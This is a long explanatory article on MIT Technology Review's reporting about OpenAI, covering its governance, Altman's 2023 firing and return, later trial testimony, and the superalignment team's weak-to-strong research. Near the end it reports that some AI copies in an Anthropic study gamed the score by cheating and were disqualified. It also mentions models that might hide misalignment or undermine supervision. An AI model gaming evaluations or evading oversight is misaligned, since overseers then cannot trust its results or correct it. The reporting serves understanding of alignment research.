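# MIT Technology Review's coverage of OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis and later turmoil

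## OpenAI and the magazine's reporting on it before November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The leaders of its long-term safety team left the following year, and in October 2025 the company replaced the legal structure that had given the board its power. *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published since 1899, covered all of this. It had been writing about OpenAI since the day after the founders announced it.

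In 2020, Karen Hao wrote the magazine's first long investigation of OpenAI. Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, published an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist three weeks before the firing. Melissa Heikkilä wrote about the crisis as it unfolded, and James O'Donnell and Michelle Kim covered the company in later years. Some of their work appeared in the magazine's two newsletters, The Algorithm (weekly, on AI) and The Download (every weekday, on technology in general).

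### From charity to capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory so that it would have no shareholders to repay. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk co-chaired the organisation, Sutskever directed the research and Brockman ran the engineering. Their backers, including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

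MIT Technology Review's first report on OpenAI, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), was friendly and expressed little worry. Its writer had spent the week at the field's main conference in Montreal, where one symposium dealt with ethics and most of the technical papers gave little reason to fear for humanity. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, seemed to the writer to be far from even a toddler's intelligence.

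By March 2019 the founders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than they had budgeted. A charity can't sell shares, so OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid structure in a post signed by Brockman and Sutskever. The nonprofit set up a company beneath it, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and offer employees something like equity. OpenAI called the company "capped-profit" because it limited both groups' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

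Several rules were meant to keep the money from steering the company:

- The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP, whose first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time.
- Where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, as over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake by it. The paperwork opened with a large purple box to that effect.

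About 100 people then worked at OpenAI, and according to the announcement they were focused on new technology and "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts Microsoft's total investment at more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a capped share of future profits but without a seat on the nonprofit's board.

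OpenAI's directors were supposed to represent "humanity", whereas directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. *Non-profit motives*, an article written within a week or so of the firing, takes the word from the Charter. The directors could add or remove board members by majority vote, and nobody had authority over them. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, by then chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) stated that these three held no equity.

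In March 2019 the board had been larger, with five outsiders alongside the same three employees. Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Holden Karnofsky had since left, and Toner was the only new outsider. Five outsiders could have outvoted the staff, but three could not remove anyone unless one of the co-founders joined them.

On paper, then, four people could dismiss the head of one of the most valuable start-ups in the world without consulting its investors. But the company depended on those investors, and no clause about the Charter could oblige Microsoft to keep investing or stop employees from quitting. The capped-profit arrangement had also given both Microsoft and the employees a stake in the company's growth.

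### AGI and superintelligence

The directors were to protect OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. The term roughly means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it in more economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Time. Adgully's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever unlocks AI's future* reproduces a passage in which Sutskever told Heaven in 2023 that AGI was "not meant to be a scientific term" but a point of reference, reached when AI can do any task that a person can.

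AGI would arrive at different times under these definitions, because a system might do most paid work and still fail at things any adult can do. The difference mattered because the six-member board had the authority to decide whether and when AGI had arrived, and the company's own scientists had no settled test for it.

Superintelligence is a further step, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Mollman (2023) reported in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* that Sutskever distinguished between the two and thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. He gave Heaven the small-scale example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In the second game, it played a move that commentators thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight in every subject, not just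 Go.

### Hao's profile of February 2020

Hao went to see how the hybrid was working in its first year. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with the employees' annual vote on when AGI would arrive. Half of them bet it would come within 15 years, though many researchers elsewhere still doubted that it was possible at all.

The company let her spend three days at its office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), and she conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. She found a gap between "what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors". Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), the fullest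 digest of the piece, reports her explanation that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had, over time, worn down the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Employees described an organisation preoccupied with secrecy, its image and keeping its staff loyal. The Charter had become close to scripture, and employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to it.

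She traces OpenAI's funding from the original $1 billion pledge, through the discovery that keeping up with DeepMind would cost far more, to the for-profit arm. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*'s summary of the article, some critics thought the cap on investors' profits, set at 100 times the investment, was a ploy to feed expectations of enormous returns. The cap was so high that it would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the great financial successes in history.

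Part of the profile's finding needs no inside source. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to share its work freely and to operate without financial obligations, and by 2019 it had investors. The claims about secrecy and loyalty rest on what employees told Hao. The number of interviews makes these claims considerably more credible, though readers could not check each one. The same facts also allow a more charitable reading, which OpenAI itself had put forward in 2019. It argued that it could not influence how AGI turned out unless it could afford to build it, and that the hybrid structure was the least bad way to raise the money. Hao's evidence does not refute that argument, but it does show that OpenAI had already given up much of what it promised in 2015, well before it had a product the public had heard of.

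OpenAI took the article badly. *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*, an excerpt from Hao's book *Empire of AI* that the magazine published in May 2025, gives the fullest account of its reaction. Hao recalls pressing Brockman and Sutskever in 2019 to explain why AGI deserved billions of dollars, and finding their answers vague. After the article was published, she writes, the company refused to speak to her for three years. Altman told employees in an email that the piece was bad for OpenAI but not catastrophic, and he accepted as fair its point about the gap between the company's image and reality. By Hao's account, he proposed to adjust the public messaging and was more troubled by the leak of internal documents.

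Hao is retelling, five years later, a quarrel she was part of. She told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book, apart from a post by Altman just before publication that alluded to it, so the company's version is missing. The email is more reliable because it records what Altman wrote at the time. Her impressions of the early interviews are harder to assess because she wrote them down for this book after OpenAI had shut her out and the events of 2023 had made her early suspicions seem justified.

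### Heaven's interview with Sutskever

By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI was a much bigger company. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had reached 100 million users in under two months, and Altman had spent much of the summer touring the world to meet politicians and speak to full auditoriums. Sutskever seldom gave interviews. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* quotes an extract in which Heaven describes him as a slow, careful talker who went to work, went home and did little else.

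Sutskever's standing inside the company was higher than his public profile suggested. As a student of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he had helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded the field to take deep learning seriously, and he had then worked at Google. Dalton Caldwell of the start-up investor Y Combinator told Heaven he remembered Altman counting on Sutskever's name to attract other researchers, as reprinted in AIPressRoom's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*.

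In the interview, which the magazine published on 26 October, Heaven reported that Sutskever's new priority was to work out how to stop a superintelligence from escaping human control, rather than to build the next GPT or image generator. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike had set up a team for what OpenAI called superalignment. "It's obviously important that any superintelligence anyone builds does not go rogue," he told Heaven. He hoped for machines that would feel towards people as parents feel towards their children. Heaven also reported that several well-known critics of the industry had mocked the team's announcement that July.

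In February 2022, Sutskever posted that the large neural networks of the day might be slightly conscious. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at Google DeepMind, replied that a large field of wheat might likewise be slightly pasta. When Heaven raised the post, Sutskever laughed but stood by it. He compared a language model to a Boltzmann brain, a thought experiment in which random fluctuations of matter assemble a brain that exists for a moment and then vanishes. Whatever is there during a conversation with the model is likewise gone when the conversation ends. In the version published in Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), Heaven asked whether he meant that something is present while the network is running. Sutskever said that he was not sure, but that it was possible and hard to argue against.

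As the interview was ending, he asked what place people would have among machines cleverer than they are, even if they managed to keep superintelligence from going rogue. One possibility, he said, was that "many people will choose to become part AI", with the most daring going first. When Heaven asked whether he would do it himself, he said that he did not know, that he had thought about it, and that the true answer was maybe. Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023) went further, reporting that he might be among the first.

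Heaven called much of what Sutskever said wild, though less wild than it would have sounded a year or two before. He noted that many researchers thought AGI would need a major conceptual breakthrough, and some thought it would never come. According to the magazine's newsletter summary in Michael Dukakis Institute's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, the trouble with a technology that doesn't exist is that "you can say whatever you want ...".

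### What the two pieces let a reader foresee

Someone who had read both articles by early November 2023 would have known roughly where OpenAI was under strain. Hao had described a company whose need for money conflicted with its stated purpose, and that conflict had since grown. Heaven had shown that OpenAI's most respected scientist now worried mainly about where the technology was heading. Anyone who also looked up the board would have seen that this scientist was one of three co-founders on it, and that the outside members needed one co-founder's vote to remove another. Hao's remarks about loyalty and funding might also have suggested that a chief executive popular with staff and investors would be hard to remove permanently.

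Heaven's interview and Hao's article did not foreshadow the firing itself. Nothing in the interview sets Sutskever against Altman. Sutskever comes across as absorbed in his research and content to do it at OpenAI, and Heaven had no evident reason to ask him about the board. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) later reported in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that he had been planning a refuge for the day when machines became smarter than people, so his private fears went further than the interview's hopeful talk of parents and children. Hao's article concerned how OpenAI dealt with the public. In November the board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors themselves, and neither piece had discussed his candor with them.

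The interview may also have led readers to attribute Altman's firing to safety concerns before the evidence was available. The day after the firing, Mollman drew on it for a profile of Sutskever, which also cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to commercialise the technology. The interview was the most recent long record of Sutskever's views, and it was almost entirely about the dangers of superintelligence. In its statement, the board did not mention safety as a reason for the firing.

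## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November, a day before they announced Altman's dismissal, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever) signed a document that ended his employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026) pieced this together in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* from testimony and exhibits in the lawsuit that Musk later brought against the company.

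On Friday afternoon Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and the board published its statement about his lack of candour. OpenAI announced that Brockman would step down as chair but stay at the company and report to Murati. He quit in protest instead. The directors praised Murati at length but gave no example of anything Altman had misstated or withheld, so people on X came up with their own theories about the firing.

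Murati, whom the directors had just promoted, then moved to rehire Altman, according to a recap by Fortune (2023). Hundreds of employees posted hearts in support of him, and many added "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The remaining directors also met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed those talks under oath and said he had been "not excited" by the idea.

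On Sunday the board insisted that its decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". That evening Altman and Murati began an exchange of 78 text messages that ran into Monday morning. He asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad". She replied that they looked very bad, because the directors had taken her through their reasons and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. She described their choice, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as "rando twitch guy".

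Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had meanwhile offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. In a letter to the board, employees threatened to accept. Murati signed first, and within days the letter had more than 750 names, including Sutskever's. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Sutskever later told the court he had changed sides to save the company from destruction. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would leave, according to a book excerpt by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal that is summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

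On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Altman formally resumed his post on the 29th, with a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four signatories to keep a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

### "What's next for OpenAI"

Heikkilä and Heaven published the magazine's main article on the crisis, *What's next for OpenAI* (2023), on Monday 20 November, when Altman was still out of OpenAI and apparently about to join Microsoft. Heikkilä introduced it in The Algorithm, summing up the weekend as "an AI-safety coup, chaos, and a new job at Microsoft for Altman", though Altman never took the job.

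Calling the firing a "coup" was loaded, because the nonprofit's rules plainly gave the directors the power to remove Altman. McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Heikkilä and Heaven explained the firing mainly as a clash between releasing products quickly and doing research carefully. They supported this with a previously unpublished remark that Sutskever had made to the magazine in September. He had said that tension was inevitable in a fast-moving organisation, and that he saw the pull between product and research as a spur to progress. The remark is weak evidence that this tension led to the firing, since Sutskever was describing it as healthy. He also later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman since at least the previous autumn,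 over conduct he did not mention in the remark.

They saw Microsoft as the winner, because it stood to gain OpenAI's leaders and perhaps most of its staff. Nadella had described the companies' relationship to Mat Honan, the magazine's editor in chief, as "codependent", which proved more accurate. He testified in 2026 that he had made the job offers to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment, Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Microsoft did end the week with more influence. Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and told the court that she found this terrifying, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

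The article also described the crisis as part of a wider split in the field between people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and people who think the harm it already does deserves more attention. Toner, who testified that most of her work at Georgetown concerns "catastrophic risks", belongs to the first group. But the split explains little about the firing, because none of the directors who testified described a dispute over which kind of harm to prioritize.

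Heikkilä and Heaven made three forecasts, all assuming that Altman would not return. OpenAI might slow down under Shear, who had publicly favoured slower AI development. It might turn towards Sutskever's superalignment research. And its employees might leave for Microsoft in large numbers.

The board reversed itself the next day and all three failed. Shear left after a few days. In his message on returning, which OpenAI published, Altman listed research and "full-stack safety efforts" as his first priority and improving and releasing products as his second, so he was not planning a slowdown. Sutskever, the natural leader of any turn to superalignment, lost his board seat, and Altman wrote only that they were discussing how he could continue at the company. As for the exodus, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and he welcomed back three researchers who had left during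 the crisis.

Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Even if that was true then, the threat of an exodus had swayed them by Tuesday.

### Safety, candour and the Q* rumour

Shear contradicted the safety explanation almost at once. When he took the job, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning beforehand and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His account carries some weight because he favoured caution himself, so a dispute over safety would have suited his views, and he had no obvious reason to protect Altman.

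On 22 November, Reuters published a more dramatic version of the safety explanation. It reported that, before the firing, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery was a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Understanding AI pointed out in _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ that Reuters had not been able to see the letter. The Information, a technology news site, had published its own story on the model. Palazzolo, one of its reporters, called that story "a tad more circumspect" in _Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI_.

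Heikkilä responded with an article that AIPressRoom reprinted as _Unpacking the hype around OpenAI's rumored new Q* model_. She treated the link to the firing as a rumour, noted that OpenAI would not comment, and asked specialists how much such a breakthrough would matter if real. Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh told her that mathematics is a benchmark for reasoning and that a machine able to reason about it might learn other tasks that build on existing information, such as writing computer code. Li thought the algorithms and architectures of the time could not do mathematics reliably. Katie Collins, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, explained that many problems require planning over several steps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning.

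According to the reports, the model could solve mathematics problems at a primary-school level. Collins said, "I don't think it immediately gets us to AGI or scary situations." Heikkilä concluded that solving such problems "doesn't signal the birth of a superintelligence".

Her approach weakened the rumour without disproving it. Expert doubts about Q* do not show what the directors believed, since directors can be alarmed by something that outside experts would dismiss. Later evidence came from press accounts of the 2026 trial, in which none of the witnesses who explained the firing mentioned a letter about a breakthrough.

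### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to find out what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 but did not release the report itself.

According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that they were within their rights to dismiss him, but that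 his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman regained his board seat the same day.

Taken at face value, this rules out both the "AI-safety coup" and the clash over speed as explanations. But two directors who owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman had commissioned the review, and outsiders could not check the summary against the evidence. Zilis told the court that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

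The summary also leaves open the central question of whether the directors were right about Altman's candour. WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which establishes what the directors believed.

### The testimony of 2026

Much more detail emerged in the spring of 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Musk's case. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". His memo was 52 pages long. He said that Altman undermined executives and set them against one another, and that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI.

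Toner said in a recorded deposition that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Several of her examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. She described learning that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval (Local News Matters, 2026). When GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, again without a review, Altman told the directors that it did not need one. She had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later discovered that it had approved only one.

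Murati's best-known example was also about a safety review. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review.

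*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* noted that The New Yorker had earlier identified this model as GPT-4 Turbo. If that is right, Murati and Toner contradict each other on whether the review took place. They agree that Altman had said it was unnecessary.

Other grievances had little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he did not profit from it. After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, Altman misinformed another director about McCauley's view on removing her from the board, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises. More broadly, she argued that the nonprofit structure could work only if the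 company's leaders kept the board informed, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

Her argument connects the two explanations, because a director who can't rely on what the chief executive reports about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if she has no objection to any particular model. The board's complaint about candour and Shear's denial of a specific safety dispute could therefore both be true while safety was still a large part of why candour mattered. WilmerHale ruled out safety concerns entirely, which is harder to reconcile with Toner's testimony that Altman did not give the board complete information about the risks of OpenAI's products.

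A document that Murati wrote in September 2022 gives some support to the magazine's other explanation, the clash over speed. She complained to Altman that the company's approach was to "do-everything and do it fast", and that its main goal had become $100 million in revenue by whatever means. Yet she told the court that her concerns were "completely management related", and she had wanted Altman to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing because she feared "the company completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that she herself would determine the outcome.

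These witnesses' accounts warrant some caution. Musk, whose lawyers presented much of this evidence, owns a competitor of OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman came back. But Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company. Murati had put her complaints about Altman's management in writing more than a year before the firing. The witnesses' accounts of Altman's conduct are similar enough that a shared grudge seems unlikely to explain them all.

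Altman denied the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice reported that he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and instead attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His explanation is close to WilmerHale's wording, which also leaves out who broke the trust.

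### Altman's hold on OpenAI

Hao had left the magazine by 2023 and was writing for The Atlantic, as she explained on a podcast that Tech Policy Press transcribed in *The Saga at OpenAI*. She and Charlie Warzel reported there during the crisis that it was the climax of a long struggle between one camp eager to commercialise AI and another afraid of what it might do. Their reading was close to Heikkilä and Heaven's but drew on more history, and the later testimony qualifies it in the same way. Scientific American concluded more harshly in *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* that the nonprofit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

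By the end of the month Heikkilä was making much the same argument. In her 27 November newsletter, reproduced in Stephen's Lighthouse's _The Q* hypothesis_, she remarked sarcastically that OpenAI had replaced the only two women on its board with white men. The ending of her Q* article appears, lightly altered and uncredited, in *Rumours still swirl around OpenAI's human level AI "Q"* (Griffin, 2023). That ending describes the board as an "internal kill switch" against harmful technology and argues that the week had shown profit would always win at such companies. European Union lawmakers were then finishing the AI Act and arguing over how far developers of the most advanced models should regulate themselves, and the week's events had made self-regulation harder to defend.

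One episode is weak evidence that profit "will always prevail". According to both WilmerHale and Murati, the directors also handled the firing badly, and employees might have behaved differently if they had heard a convincing explanation on the first day. Altman came close to agreeing with the narrower point about the kill switch. He said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure.

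In December 2025, two years after the crisis, the magazine published James O'Donnell's *A brief history of Sam Altman's hype*, which reviewed Altman's public statements about AI over the years. O'Donnell argued that Altman was often the most persuasive voice behind the boldest claims about the technology, and that he had presented its future as wonderful or catastrophic depending on what he needed at the time, such as money for OpenAI or an advantage over a rival. Few of the claims could be proved when he made them, and most led to the conclusion that OpenAI needed enormous sums to steer AI the right way. Investors and the public could not check these claims about machines that did not yet exist in the way that the directors in 2023 could check what Altman told them against a safety board's records.

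## The superalignment team and the departures of 2024

### The promise of July 2023

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published four months before the firing, Sutskever and Leike announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They gave themselves four years, until July 2027. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The deadline and the 20% figure gave outsiders some hope of checking whether OpenAI kept its promise.

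The two men admitted that OpenAI had no way to control a superintelligence. Companies steered their chatbots mainly by having people rate the answers and training the models to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether that code was safe to run.

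Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast computing power to let it do much of the remaining work. The team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate it, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

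### The weak-to-strong experiment

Heaven described the team's first results in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, in an article that AIPressRoom reprinted as *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*. He explained that because superhuman machines did not exist, the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. The setup was like a third grader teaching a 12th grader.

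For each task the researchers went through three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained the large model separately on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then worked out the share of the performance gap recovered:

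(strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of those points, or half the gap. A result of zero would mean that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a result of one would mean that it did as well as it did with correct answers.

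On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model of GPT-2's ability. It could outperform its teacher because it had already learned most of the relevant skills from its original training on large amounts of text, and needed the labels only to identify which skill to apply. But the strong models also copied some of their teachers' errors, so Burns and colleagues tried a training rule that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the rule raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

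Heaven reported the language results differently, writing that GPT-4 did "20% to 70% better" than its teacher. The paper's percentages are shares of the gap, and he seems to have reworded such shares as an improvement over GPT-2. In the example above, recovering 20% to 70% of the gap would give the strong model a score between 66% and 81%, which is 10% to 35% better than the weak model's 60%. A score 70% better than 60% would be 102%, which is impossible. The teacher was also a small model from the same family as GPT-4, similar in ability to GPT-2 but not GPT-2 itself.

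Heaven described the results as mixed, which matches the paper. On chess puzzles, the strong model recovered almost none of the gap when trained by the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher, the share recovered fell as the student grew. Training in stages helped, with the small model training a slightly larger one, which then trained the next. The weakest results came from predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI uses such predictions to train ChatGPT. The strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

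Pavel Izmailov, a member of the team, told Heaven it was "a really surprising and positive result" that GPT-4 outdid its teacher at all. Thilo Hagendorff, an alignment researcher at the University of Stuttgart, found the idea interesting but suspected that GPT-2 was too dumb to be a good teacher, because it tends to produce nonsense on anything slightly complex. He wanted to know what would happen with GPT-3. The paper partly addresses these points. On the language questions, the small model was trained on correct answers and only had to choose between two options. The researchers also tried teachers of many sizes, and students with better teachers generally recovered a larger share of the gap.

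Hagendorff's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a superintelligence might hide its true behaviour and pretend to be aligned. The experiment does not test for this. Sutskever and Leike had conceded in a footnote to their July announcement that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. They planned to build misaligned models to address this problem, so the team's wider plan included work that the experiment left out.

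Burns and colleagues gave two further reasons why the real problem might be harder than their version of it. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily give the answer a person would give, including any errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models. Second, GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing about tasks like those in the test, whereas no text shows how to do something beyond human ability.

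Alongside the results, OpenAI announced a $10 million fund for outside research on superalignment. The fund offered grants of up to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 to graduate students. OpenAI also released the code for *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) so that others could repeat the experiments.

Others took up the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares people and AI on the same measure, using two small, publicly available models. Two researchers spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also did well on mathematics (94%) and less well on coding (47%), but it produced no statistically significant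 improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some of the copies cheated, including one that ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model always to pick the most common answer. The researchers disqualified such entries.

This comes close to the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike wanted, at least on a problem with a single score to improve. Anthropic cautioned that most alignment problems are much less tidy. OpenAI had disbanded the team that set the problem almost two years before Anthropic's study.

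### May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, and OpenAI had reportedly already fired another member of the superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over a leak.

Leike explained his resignation on Friday. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports these comments alongside Sutskever's farewell, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

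Sutskever's good wishes are weaker evidence than Leike's complaint because, whatever Leike himself had signed, people leaving OpenAI that month took a risk by criticising it but not by praising it. OpenAI was then making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who broke them could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox uncovered the terms, Altman said that he had not known about them, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that it was changing the paperwork. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) also reported that, within weeks of leaving, Sutskever founded his own company to build safe AI.

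OpenAI dissolved the team that Friday and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. It told Wired that its other research efforts would absorb the work, according to Quartz. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, took over Leike's role.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes". They stressed rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and learning from experience with each model. The superalignment team, by contrast, had tried to prepare for models that nobody could yet test.

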